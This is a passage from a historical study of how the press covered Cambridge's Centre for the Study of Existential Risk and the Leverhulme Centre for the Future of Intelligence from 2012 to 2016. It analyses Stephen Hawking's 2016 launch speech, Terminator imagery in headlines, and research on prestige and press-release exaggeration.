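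McBain's report contains errors. Like others before her, she wrote that Rees gave humanity a 50-50 chance of surviving to 2100, although he meant civilisation. She also wrote that FHI and CSER relied on donations from individual philanthropists. This was roughly true of CSER, but Ó hÉigeartaigh had told Beckstead that more than 80 per cent of FHI's money came from industry and academic funders.

| Article | Kind of piece | People quoted | Danger put first | Jokes |
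|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent, September 2013 | News report of a speech | Rees, Spiegelhalter | Cyber attacks | In the headline |
| Whitehead, March 2014 | Feature | Rees, Price | Synthetic biology | None |
| The Guardian's Weekend magazine, August 2014 | Long profile | Rees, Price, Tallinn, Dasgupta | Killer viruses | Throughout |
| McBain, September 2014 | Long report | Bostrom, Dewey, Ord, Price, Rees, Tallinn | AI | About the people |

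Journalists were giving the subject more space than most had in November 2012, and more of them met the people they wrote about. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a launch attracts short news stories, while any coverage of an organisation two years later is usually a feature. Long articles were not new, since Bryan Appleyard had written one for the Sunday Times in the week of the launch. Without even a rough count like the one Manfred made on LessWrong in 2012, nobody can say how typical these four pieces were.

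Journalists kept using film imagery, but much of it now described the scientists. The Terminator suggests that the danger is AI, while rescuers such as Bruce Willis, the A-Team and the Mail's superheroes suit a plague or an asteroid just as well. The rescuer imagery was more flattering to the founders and less misleading about the range of risks CSER studied, and it lasted. Biba (2015), in *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, interviewed Rees for Scientific American about telling science fiction from real dangers. Benson (2017), in *Meet Earth's Guardians, the real-world X-men and women*, compared the researchers to comic-book mutants and quoted one of them, Shahar Avin, as saying of AI, "It won't be about The Terminator!" Avin thought an algorithm for selling online advertisements was a more likely culprit.

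Climate change did badly out of the attention to AI. In Labaree (2014), in *Our science-fiction apocalypse*, Bostrom said that global warming was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, and that even a loss of 20 per cent of the world's output would be "lost in the noise" over the long term. Michael Brooks had complained in 2012 that projects like Cambridge's neglected the poor countries that climate change might destroy, and Bostrom's remark supports that complaint. (CSER's website dates the article to 10 May 2014, but it looks back on a "summer of bad news", so 5 October, with the day and month reversed, is more likely.)

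### The first researchers

The Guardian had reported that CSER would be properly up and running in September 2014. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this referred to CSER's meeting with the German government in Berlin on 19 September. He also said that CSER appeared to have won its first foundation grant, but didn't name the foundation.

Recruitment began the following spring. On 22 March 2015 CSER (2015) advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers to work on "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk", a project that PhilJobs' *Postdoctoral researcher* gave as lasting two years. It had three subprojects ready:

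- the ethics and evaluation of extreme risks, with Dasgupta
- horizon-scanning, or looking systematically for new dangers, with the zoologist William Sutherland
- responsible innovation, with Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy, which had hosted Tallinn's lecture in 2012

None of the three was specifically about AI, the subject of most of CSER's publicity. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked for help reaching disciplines that had heard little about existential risk. He later reported that the ten best applicants came in roughly equal numbers from people already in the field, ordinary academic advertisements and approaches to specialist research groups. He believed everyone CSER hired was new to the field.

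CSER appointed three researchers. Avin, a philosopher of science, came from Google in September 2015. Yang Liu, a decision theorist from Columbia University, followed in October to work on problems relevant to long-term AI. Bonnie Wintle, from an Australian centre for biosecurity research, was to start on horizon-scanning in February 2016. Avin was CSER's first full-time researcher, and he arrived nearly three years after the newspapers had announced a "new faculty". By then Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI to become CSER's full-time executive director, and CSER paid for half of Price's time as academic director.

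On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded £1 million to FHI and CSER for a joint centre on AI. It was the largest grant in a programme worth nearly $7 million that had attracted almost 300 applicants. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported that the money came from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project and that academic reviewers had assessed the applications. But Musk advised CSER, and Tallinn had helped to found both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, so the grant is weak evidence that CSER had convinced anyone new.

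The Templeton World Charity Foundation's grant to Price, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, is better evidence because it came from a charity outside that circle. It ran from October 2015 to September 2018, though the foundation's page leaves the amount blank. It paid for four more posts, which CSER advertised on 5 October in *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. One researcher would investigate whether the culture of science is badly suited to managing extreme risks, as Price had argued to journalists in 2012 when explaining the reason for having a centre.

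CSER hoped to have nine or ten postdoctoral researchers by the end of 2016. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for a second Cambridge centre, devoted to AI (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015). This was more than 160 times what Tallinn had given to start CSER.

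## The second centre and Stephen Hawking's opening speech, December 2015 to October 2016

In December 2014 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, invited British universities to propose research centres on subjects of their own choosing. It offered each winner up to £10 million over ten years. It wanted to encourage "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" that could transform a field, according to its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015).

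Each university could lead only one bid. In Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blogger who handled the selection at one university recalled that their heart sank at the news, because choosing between colleagues required tact and answering many emails. Cambridge chose the AI centre over any other idea its academics had for the money, which was a greater commitment than lending the university's name to CSER's announcement in 2012.

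CFI was also an unusual winner because its director was a philosopher and it belonged to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities. When the Leverhulme Trust ran the competition again, the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* described many of the first round's proposals as "framed primarily in physical and life science terms". Cambridge called CFI's grant "unprecedented", but the trust set the same maximum grant for the other new centres, including one for forensic science.

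### How CFI was set up

The proposal took shape at CSER, where Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director, and at CRASSH, the humanities research centre that hosted CSER. CSER said in a notice posted on 3 December, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), that the new centre would work closely with it but be a "stand-alone centre".

Huw Price led CFI. His deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, Cambridge's professor of information engineering and a specialist in machine learning. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, named the leaders at the three partner universities: Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Three of these five people worked on AI itself, whereas none of CSER's first eight advisers had held a post in computer science.

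The length of the grant mattered at least as much as its size. The £10 million was not lavish when spread over ten years and four universities, since FHI alone had been spending about £700,000 a year in 2014. But CSER had hired its first researchers for a two-year project, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped a ten-year centre would let talented people expect lasting careers in the field. He planned about ten postdoctoral posts, which would probably start in April 2017.

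Stephen Cave, a philosopher, writer and former diplomat, became executive director. He told Business Insider (*Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre*) that the core team numbered about 15 at the opening and that CFI was starting to recruit about 12 postdoctoral researchers. Many would work elsewhere or keep their existing offices. CFI opened with the money and people that CSER had lacked in November 2012, but most of its research was still to come.

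### The first projects

Cambridge spoke of seven projects for the first three years and named four of them. The Sociable's *Stephen Hawking inaugurates artificial intelligence research center at Cambridge* (2016) listed nine:

- **Science, Value and the Future of Intelligence:** how ideas of value enter the science of intelligence
- **Policy and Responsible Innovation:** how technologists and policymakers could work together
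- **The Value Alignment Problem:** ways to stop AI systems from acting against human values by accident
- **Kinds of Intelligence:** what "general" intelligence means, with help from psychology, neuroscience and robotics
- **Autonomous Weapons:** the prospects for regulating them
- **AI: Agents and Persons:** whether a machine could be an agent or a person, and how that would change people's idea of themselves
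- **Politics and Policy:** what AI might do to democratic accountability and representation
- **Trust and Transparency:** how to make AI systems reliable and their workings visible
- **Horizon Scanning and Road-Mapping:** which breakthroughs might come and what they would do to society

Autonomous weapons were already a matter for governments, while the personhood of machines could probably wait for decades. The projects on value alignment and transparency connected these immediate and distant concerns. Cave explained the connection to Agence France-Presse (AFP), saying that people need to be very sure a system is trustworthy before they delegate important decisions to it (Guihaire, 2016, *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*). That applies to a program that screens loan applications as much as to a machine cleverer than its makers.

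A bank can test a loan program on old cases and correct it when it goes wrong. The founders of CSER worried about a machine that had become more capable than the people checking it. The same methods might not work on such a machine, and experience with simpler systems might be poor preparation for it.

The projects were also meant to build a new community. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a later account for philosophers of science, Price called them its "root structure", because each would draw in researchers from fields that had not dealt with AI before. By then there were ten projects, including a new one about the stories people tell about AI.

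### How Cambridge announced the new centre

The University of Cambridge's press release of December 2015, *The future of intelligence*, was about AI alone. The press office described the centre's subject as "opportunities and challenges", and used the word "opportunities" four times but never "extinction". The 2012 release had been about "extinction-level" risks, with AI as one of several. It had also mentioned I. J. Good, the gorillas and Tallinn's thoughts about his own death, all of which the 2015 release left out.

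The argument for why AI might matter had hardly changed since 2012, when the University of Cambridge reasoned that thinking machines must be possible because biology had already fitted a thinking thing into a skull. The new release opened with human-level intelligence that "happens inside our skulls", and went on to machines free of biology's limits that might become much cleverer than people. However, only the 2012 text gave examples of how AI might kill people.

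Price had been the only person quoted directly in 2012, but this release also quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh and Ghahramani. Ghahramani pointed to what machines could already do, such as recognising images, translating and driving cars. This was a firmer basis than the growth in computing power that Price and Tallinn had relied on. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CFI would put CSER's worries about high-level AI "in a broader context". The same day, he wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website, whose readers already took those worries seriously, that CFI would have the long-term safety of AI "at its core". The two descriptions are compatible, but each suited its audience.

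The press office also appealed to outside authorities, quoting Russell as calling human-level AI "the biggest event in human history" and adding that Hawking "agrees". The phrase appears in the article that both men had signed in 2014, so Hawking's agreement was hardly independent. The release identified Russell as a collaborator but didn't mention that Hawking was an adviser to CSER, whose director had helped to develop the proposal.

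Price also used Cambridge's name differently for the second centre. In 2012 he had appealed to Cambridge's age, joking that CSER aimed to improve the chances of people being around for the university's thousandth anniversary. In 2015 he listed Charles Babbage, Alan Turing and Margaret Boden as alumni, which gave Cambridge a claim to AI in particular. Oxford made its own claim in a separate announcement from the Oxford Martin School, in which Bostrom called his institute "a world-leading pioneer". The announcement also mentioned that the New Yorker had just published a long article about him.

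The local paper, the Cambridge News, reported that the centre would "move away from science fiction", in a story that began with "Doctor Who" and HAL from "2001: A Space Odyssey". The story's headline and opening survive in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Cambridge University launches £10 million AI research centre*, a repost by an American group concerned with catastrophic risks. Neither attributes the quoted words to anyone, and the university's release does not mention science fiction. Someone at Cambridge may well have said them to the paper, since Price and Tallinn had been urging people since August 2012 to stop treating intelligent machines as science fiction. An editor may also have put quotation marks around a summary, as the tabloids apparently did with "Terminator studies".

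Other outlets also referred to science fiction in their coverage. Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre* included a still from "Ex Machina", a film released that year about a humanoid robot, and Digital Trends introduced AI as "once the realm of science fiction".

### What Hawking said on 19 October 2016

CFI opened ten months later in Cambridge's David Attenborough Building. The university gave reporters the most quotable part of Hawking's speech in advance. *Ambitious new centre launches at University of Cambridge* (Arnstein, 2016), posted on the morning of 18 October, already included the line about "the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity". Ghahramani introduced the talk the next evening, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016).

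The speech is about 400 words long, and CFI posted the text and a recording (Hawking, 2016, in *LCFI Launch*). Hawking opened with a joke that people spend a great deal of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so it was a welcome change to study the future of intelligence. He said that everything civilisation has achieved, from fire to cosmology, came from human intelligence.

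He then said he believed there was "no deep difference" between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can, and concluded that computers could in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. Only the claim about matching follows, because a machine that can do only what a brain does would be no better than a brain. The four scientists had supplied the missing step in their 2014 article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, where they wrote that no law of physics prevents an arrangement of particles that computes better than the human brain.

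Hawking cited self-driving cars and the computer that had won at the board game Go earlier that year as signs of progress, and he expected much more in the coming decades. He hoped that AI might help repair some of the damage that industrialisation had done to nature. He added that people would "surely" aim to end disease and poverty.

Hawking then warned of powerful autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and great disruption to the economy. Each of these dangers requires only people with bad intentions or poor judgement and machines somewhat better than those of 2016. He added that AI might one day "develop a will of its own" that conflicted with people's.

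Hawking had been more careful a year earlier. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his answers to questions from the public. A teacher of AI complained of having to hold "The Terminator Conversation" with every class because students had read that Hawking believed in evil machines. Hawking replied that the media often misrepresented what people said, and that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He said a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal could harm people without malice, just as somebody building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants.

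To most listeners, "a will of its own" suggests a machine that turns against its makers, as in "The Terminator". The phrase could also describe a machine with a badly chosen goal, since that goal would conflict with what people want. Hawking used the phrase himself this time, so the newspapers were not solely to blame for how they interpreted it.

Much of the rest of the speech closely followed the 2014 article, with Go replacing the quiz show "Jeopardy!" and Siri as examples. Hawking left out the article's hope for an end to war and its explanation of how machines might repeatedly improve their own design. Without that explanation, his audience heard that AI might exceed human intelligence but not why it might do so quickly.

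Hawking ended by recalling that he and "a few others" had called in 2014 for more research. "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!" he said. Those listening had included the director of a centre he had advised since 2013.

### Where "the best or the worst thing" came from

In his most famous sentence of the evening, Hawking predicted that powerful AI would prove "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and he added that nobody yet knew which. The 2015 press release had quoted an earlier version from his Reddit answers that October, and a similar line had appeared in the joint article of 2014. Eugene Wei's blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* reproduces the version that the Huffington Post ran that April, a few weeks before the Independent's.

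The oldest known version is by the physicist Max Tegmark, not Hawking. It appears in *Life As We Know It*, his answer to the question that the online magazine Edge put to scientists for 2013. The essay is about the intelligence explosion, or "singularity". It shares other phrases with the 2014 article, including machines "out-inventing" human researchers and "out-manipulating" human leaders. Tegmark signed both, so he probably wrote those parts of the article. The essay also contains the question about "our descendants or our conquerors" that an English professor had attacked in an open letter to CSER.

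| When | Source | What AI would be |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tegmark, in Edge | It "could be" the best or worst thing |
| April and May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, in The Independent and elsewhere | "Potentially" the best or worst thing |
| October 2015 | Hawking on Reddit, in Tegmark | "Likely to be" either the best or worst thing |
| October 2016 | Hawking at the opening of CFI | It "will be" either the best or the worst thing |

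The claim grew more certain each time. The progress of those years may have been a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it was no reason to rule out an outcome between the extremes, such as a technology that made people richer and caused a good deal of harm. The final version ruled that out. It sounds more modest than it is because it leaves open only which extreme will come true.

Tegmark's original also argued that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a lifetime, people should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP on studying it. In another answer for Edge, he wrote that whether thinking machines would be the best or worst thing depended on how people prepared. By October 2016 the line was so closely associated with Hawking and CFI that the centre itself mixed up the versions. CFI's *About the project* gives the Reddit wording as what Hawking said at the launch.

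### Margaret Boden's doubts

The other notable speaker was Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex, who had studied AI and the mind for decades and sat on CFI's advisory board. The University of Cambridge's press release for the opening, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, quoted her as calling AI "hugely exciting" and useful for social problems and everyday tasks. "But it has limitations," she said, "which present grave dangers given uncritical use."

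Unlike Hawking, who feared what AI might become able to do, Boden feared that people would rely on it for things it couldn't do. She had set out her reasons in *Human-level AI*, a 2015 lecture for CSER. According to the abstract, AGI was not on the horizon and might never arrive. She named three obstacles: working out which facts are relevant to a problem, the lack of a web whose contents machines could understand, and computer vision. In 2017 she was still sure that AGI was a long way off, and in Silicon Republic's *AI hype prompts awareness of human side* she called forecasts of its arrival by 2030 "nonsense in my humble opinion". Machines have become far better at judging relevance and at vision since the lecture, so her case for a long delay has lost much of its force.

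Despite her doubts, she did not oppose the centre. In the lecture she listed unemployment, computer companions and military robots as worries that did not depend on AGI, and she credited fear of the "illusory" singularity with alerting AI researchers to them. Her views fitted CFI's range of projects much better than CSER's 2012 launch material, which was mostly about AGI.

### Thirteen news stories about the opening

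News outlets in several countries reported the speech within a day or two. The count below covers all 13 English-language news stories that web searches for the speech and the centre found with a full text. It includes reprinted stories only once and leaves out comment pieces such as The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity*. It also records which stories had a picture from the Terminator films and which referred to the films in the text, two of the categories that Manfred, the LessWrong commenter, used in 2012.

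Four of the 13 stories (31 per cent) mentioned the Terminator in the text, compared with 11 of 16 in Manfred's count. Edouard Guihaire wrote for AFP that the centre would look into things ranging from smartphones to "'Terminator' style military droids". ShortList's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen* complained that Hawking had done little to dispel the idea of "Terminator-induced apocalypses". IBTimes UK's *Stephen Hawking is really worried about artificial intelligence* used the words "Terminator style" straight after Hawking's remark about a machine with its own will. The fourth story, from ScienceAlert, reused the 2012 nickname. Vice News' *Even Stephen Hawking is unsure about what AI means for us* referred instead to the television series "Westworld", in which amusement-park robots kill the visitors.

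The pictures can't be counted reliably, because websites often drop or replace them over the years. Every picture that still has a caption or file name is of Hawking. International Business Times showed him at an event in New York. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi paper, ran its version of the AFP story, *Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*, with a picture of him arriving at the launch.

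Cambridge's press office put both halves of Hawking's sentence in the title of its release, and four of the 12 headlines in the count did the same. One was from Vice News and one, judging by its web address, from International Business Times. Chacksfield's *Stephen Hawking*, for TechRadar, borrowed "the best of times, the worst of times" from Dickens, and Silicon UK's *Stephen Hawking* quoted Hawking's line. Three headlines used only the bad half: ShortList's, the NZ Herald's on a reprinted Daily Telegraph story, and Press Trust of India's *AI may be humanity's greatest disaster* (2016). The other five, including The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016), used neither.

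| Story | Terminator in the text | Half of the sentence in the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Guihaire (AFP) | Yes | Neither |
| NZ Herald (from the Telegraph) | No | Worst |
| Press Trust of India | No | Worst |
| ShortList | Yes | Worst |
| IBTimes UK | Yes | Neither, but "really worried" |
| ScienceAlert | Yes | Not counted: no headline on the copy used |
| International Business Times | No | Both |
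| Chacksfield (TechRadar) | No | Both |
| Silicon UK | No | Both |
| Vice News | No | Both, as "good or bad" |
| Business Insider | No | Neither |
| The Long and Short | No | Neither |
| The Sociable | No | Neither |

Three headlines used only the "worst" half, and none used only the good half. This is weak evidence of a preference for bad news, because three random choices between the halves would all be "worst" one time in eight. The stories were more balanced than their headlines, and all 13 reported at least one of the benefits Hawking had mentioned.

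Hawking was clearly the main attraction. Of the ten headlines whose exact wording is known, nine name him and one names Cambridge. The NZ Herald ended its story with some of his sayings on other subjects, such as which superhero he would like to be (Superman).

### What the stories got wrong

Hawking never used the word "disaster" in the speech, but the Telegraph's opening line reported him as saying that AI could be "the biggest disaster in humanity's history". Picciano copied the line the next day in *Stephen Hawking Issues Warning About Artificial Intelligence!*, and Ada Derana republished the text in Sri Lanka as *Stephen Hawking says artificial intelligence could be humanity's greatest disaster* (2016). Press Trust of India, working from the Guardian, also had "greatest disaster" in its headline, as did AI Business' *Stephen Hawking* (2016), which credited the Independent. "Disaster"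 is a fair enough summary of one half of his sentence, but omitting the other half turned it into a prediction he hadn't made.

ScienceAlert wrongly told readers that CSER "already offers courses" in subjects such as "Terminator Studies". CSER was a research centre, and "Terminator Studies" was a nickname newspapers had given it in 2012.

Guihaire's AFP report was one of only two stories in the count to quote Boden, but it changed her meaning. She had said that AI's limitations were dangerous if people used it uncritically. In the AFP version, AI presents grave dangers when "misused". This replaced her point about the weakness of the machines with the more familiar one about malicious or careless owners.

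Reporters also disagreed about whether Hawking had changed his mind. Silicon UK thought he had "mellowed", and International Business Times found him far more optimistic than before. He was far more optimistic than in his bleak remark to the BBC in December 2014, but his position had barely changed since the May 2014 article, which had the same mixture of hopes and fears. IBTimes UK called him "really worried" and printed a list of his earlier statements. It claimed that in 2014 he had feared computers becoming "self-aware", but he did not express that fear in the quotation it gave as evidence.

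None of the 13 described CFI as part of CSER, though the mistake would have been easy to make because Price directed both centres and CSER had developed the proposal for CFI. Business Insider correctly wrote that the two would work together. It also described CSER as funded by Tallinn, which had been roughly true in 2014 but was now out of date because the Templeton charity was paying for several of CSER's researchers.

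### How far the count can be trusted

Four of these 13 stories refer to the Terminator. With a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 60 per cent. This sample isn't random, because many of the stories come from technology sites and none come from the BBC, the Sun or the Daily Mail. The two tabloids did most to spread "Terminator studies" in 2012, and adding a few tabloid stories that mention film robots could change the result considerably.

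Press Trust of India, TechRadar, Silicon UK and Business Insider all credited the Guardian, so its choice of quotations influenced at least four of the 13 stories. The count also includes each text only once, regardless of how widely it spread. This matters most for the Telegraph's story, which had the darkest opening. Nobody coded the stories a second time to check the first reading, and Manfred's count has the same weakness.

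The gap between the launches also makes it hard to identify a trend. In a blog post the week of the speech, the AI writer Calum Chace recalled that newspapers had been "full of pictures of the Terminator" for a year or so, in what he called the "Great Robot Freak-Out of 2015" (Chace, 2016). He thought that the pictures got people's attention but made sensible AI researchers cringe, and that some then played down real risks or stopped talking about them. He gave no figures, but if he was right, the use of the film rose after 2012 and had only recently begun to fall when Hawking spoke.

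## How far the Cambridge name changed coverage of AI risk

The Cambridge name could have brought AI risk more coverage, more respectful coverage or coverage that explained the argument better, but one of these doesn't guarantee another. Newspapers covered CSER in November 2012 partly because the idea looked funny, and a polite report of a celebrity's speech can leave out the speaker's reasons. Huw Price had mainly hoped for respect, which is why he called the centre a "reputational counterweight".

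### More stories

The most useful comparison is between Cambridge in the spring of 2012 and Cambridge that November. The university, the founders and the subject were the same. In the earlier months the project got a few notices on specialist websites, against the 119 news sources that betterthanwell found on 26 November. The name hadn't changed, so it can't explain the jump. The likeliest causes are the university's official release, the week of publicity that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described and the Associated Press story, which papers around the world could reprint. (Reprints also inflate the 119.)

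The Cambridge name may still have been necessary for the coverage. Nobody at a little-known university sent the same release to the same reporters, so there is no direct comparison to test this.

Oxford provides the closest comparison for judging the effect of the Cambridge name. FHI had spent seven years there, at a university older than Cambridge and just as famous, and Nick Bostrom had been writing about the same dangers for even longer. Yet the forum member betterthanwell remarked that FHI and the Singularity Institute did not often get "this kind of attention". This is only one person's impression, and the university wasn't the only difference. FHI had opened before newspapers took much interest in AI, and its director was not as well known as Rees. A launch is also quicker to report than seven years of research papers.

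A university's standing seems to help its research get news coverage in general. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, checked which of 20.9 million journal articles published from 2012 to 2019 had been covered by more than 4,300 news outlets. Only 3.3 per cent had. The 50 highest-ranked universities produced 21.3 per cent of the articles and received 31.3 per cent of the citations but 42.7 per cent of the news coverage. Rank still predicted coverage after the researchers allowed for how novel each paper was and how often other scientists cited it.

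The advantage was somewhat smaller in stories that appeared more than a year after the paper. Yang and colleagues suggest that journalists use a university's prestige as a cue when research is new. CSER in November 2012 was an extreme case, because it had published nothing and reporters could judge it only by the names involved. So a Cambridge announcement probably had a better chance of coverage than one from an ordinary university. But this research concerns finished papers, not plans for a centre, and it can't explain why Cambridge succeeded where Oxford hadn't, since both rank near the top.

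For *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues used software to extract the experts quoted, and their employers, from 66,368 articles about Covid-19 that six American outlets published between January and July 2020. Higher-ranked universities got more mentions. The rank correlation was −0.379, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect one, and the top 50 supplied about half of the academic experts. Among 48 universities with highly ranked schools of public health, mentions were nearly as concentrated on a few universities as they were overall. The researchers concluded that reporters were responding to a university's "brand name" more than to relevant expertise.

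That conclusion goes a little too far, because famous universities also tend to employ more scientists, and the researchers don't seem to have allowed for that. Still, something similar happened in 2012, when reporters reported CSER's views on AI although none of its first eight advisers held a post in computer science.

Newspapers were also becoming more interested in AI before CSER existed. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched every New York Times article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that might be about AI. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. The share of articles mentioning AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, three years before CSER's launch. Optimistic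 articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level.

These figures make it likely that coverage of AI, and of the fear of losing control of it, would have grown without either centre, but they are too coarse to show whether Cambridge added to that growth. Fast and Horvitz studied one American newspaper year by year and found only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year. A paragraph counted as a mention if a single worker marked it. When the researchers checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs had been marked wrongly. It is also risky to apply American trends to Britain. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared several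 countries and found that, for almost every kind of AI risk, they differed in how often their news covered it.

The influence might also have run the other way, with growing interest in AI partly causing Cambridge's involvement. A commenter under betterthanwell's post recalled the economist Robin Hanson's argument that eminent academics avoid long shots until the subject becomes fashionable, and then take it over. The timing fits this explanation, but little other evidence does. Price worried in 2012 that the subject seemed "flakey", and he had come to it through a chance taxi ride.

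### What the press offices contributed

The effect of press releases is easier to trace than the effect of a name, because researchers can compare the wording of a release with the news that follows. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases issued in 2011 by 20 leading British universities, including Cambridge, with the papers behind them and 668 news stories, to find claims that went further than the paper did. Depending on the kind of claim, between 33 and 40 per cent of the releases contained exaggeration, and news stories were much more likely to contain it when the release did.

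| Kind of exaggeration | Share of news stories exaggerating when the release did | Share when the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a mere correlation | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or laboratory results applied to people | 86% | 10% |

The link doesn't prove that the releases were to blame, since an exciting result may tempt the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate independently. But *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that the link was still strong in 2014 and 2015, even though the share of releases that overstated causation fell from 28 to 13 per cent between the two years.

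Reporters in 2012 seem to have treated the University of Cambridge's release in much the same way. It was mostly about AI, and so was the news. The release didn't mention The Terminator, but 11 of the 16 stories in Manfred's count did, a far higher share than the 10 to 18 per cent of health stories that added an exaggeration of their own. The two figures measure different things, and CSER had no paper to check its claims against. Even so, the figures suggest that the newspapers introduced the references to the film and the university was responsible for the emphasis on AI.

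Sumner and colleagues also found that exaggerated press releases got little more coverage than others. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59 per cent got at least one news story, against 52 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Releases that included caveats were no less likely to be covered. If this holds outside health research, the press office could have explained the founders' uncertainty more fully without losing coverage.

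All 20 universities in the same data were eminent, but the share of their releases that made the news ranged from 8 to 87 per cent. Some of that range is probably luck, because the average was only 23 releases per university. Even so, so wide a range is hard to reconcile with the idea that an eminent university's name guarantees coverage.

### Rees, Hawking and the ancient university

Rees was already famous and had joined the project by the spring of 2012, so his fame, like the university's, can't explain the jump in coverage in November. Rees's fame may have made reporters more willing to use the press release once they had it. Hawking had no public connection with CSER at that point, so he can't explain any of the jump.

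Hawking's effect on coverage of the second centre, CFI, is easier to see because it made the news twice. When Cambridge announced the centre in December 2015, with its £10 million grant already in place, outlets such as the Cambridge News, Business Insider and Digital Trends covered it. When Hawking opened it ten months later, Agence France-Presse, the Guardian and the Telegraph reported what he said, and most of the headlines named him and left out Cambridge. Nobody has counted the 2015 stories, so the size of the difference is uncertain, and some of it may be because a speech gives reporters more to quote than a grant does. But Hawking's comments on AI risk had already made world news in December 2014, when he gave an interview about his speech software and had no centre to announce.

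Friendly writers also relied on famous people. In Scientific American in 2015, Biba introduced CSER as an effort involving "some of the world's greatest minds" and named Hawking first, although she was interviewing Rees.

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and other company initiatives. A third relied on sources from industry, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Elon Musk appeared in 12 per cent, so a famous person could get coverage without a university's name. Two years after Hawking's speech, companies had much more influence on British AI news than universities did. The published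 figures don't separate one university from another or go back before 2016, so Cambridge could have supplied a large or growing share of the academic sources.

Rees and Hawking are hard to separate from Cambridge, where both had spent most of their careers. Rees saw the university's standing mainly as a way to gather experts. He told the Academy of Achievement, an American organisation that interviews eminent people, that Cambridge could claim to be "the number one scientific university in Europe" and should use its "convening power" to work out which dangers deserved attention. He admitted that experts had a poor record of prediction, but thought they would still do better than anyone else. There is some evidence that Cambridge's name did attract experts, since CSER had 26 advisers by early 2014, before it had any researchers. However, becoming an adviser takes a busy professor very little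 effort.

Editors also used the Cambridge name to add colour, though it had no bearing on whether the threats were real. The contrast between an old university and wild threats, which Anders Sandberg had noticed, inspired jokes in 2012, and sympathetic writers liked it too. Benson opened a 2017 magazine feature with 50 scholars at a candlelit dinner in a fourteenth-century library at Pembroke College, and imagined an eavesdropper in the shadows.

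The contrast between an old university and the subject of human extinction probably brought CSER some extra stories in 2012, though it may also have made those stories less respectful. It can't have been enough by itself, because Oxford is also an old university, and FHI's work on human extinction there had not produced a week of headlines. Reporters also needed an occasion to write about the subject, which Cambridge's press release provided.

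### More respectful stories

Fewer stories mentioned the Terminator in 2016 than in 2012, and more described benefits as well as dangers. Cambridge's name was on both launches and nearly everything else had changed between them, so the name alone can't explain the difference in coverage.

| | CSER, November 2012 | CFI, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Several "extinction-level" risks, AI among them | AI, its benefits as well as its risks |
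| Money | Still looking for seed funding | £10 million over ten years |
| Person quoted most | Price | Hawking |
| AI's latest famous win | The quiz show "Jeopardy!" | The board game Go |
| Stories mentioning the Terminator in the text | 11 of 16 | 4 of 13 |

The drop in Terminator references in the last row may not be real. If both sets of stories had been random samples from coverage with the same share of these references, a gap at least this unlikely would turn up about one time in 15. Neither set was random, and the second included no stories from the Sun or the Daily Mail.

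If the drop is real, the change of subject could account for much of it, since the University of Cambridge no longer used the word "extinction" in its 2015 release and talked about opportunities. The events of 2014 and 2015 could account for more. By the time Hawking spoke, many AI researchers had signed the open letter on safety. A reporter in 2012 would have found few people in the field who took the danger seriously, but four years later there were many, most of whom had no connection with Cambridge.

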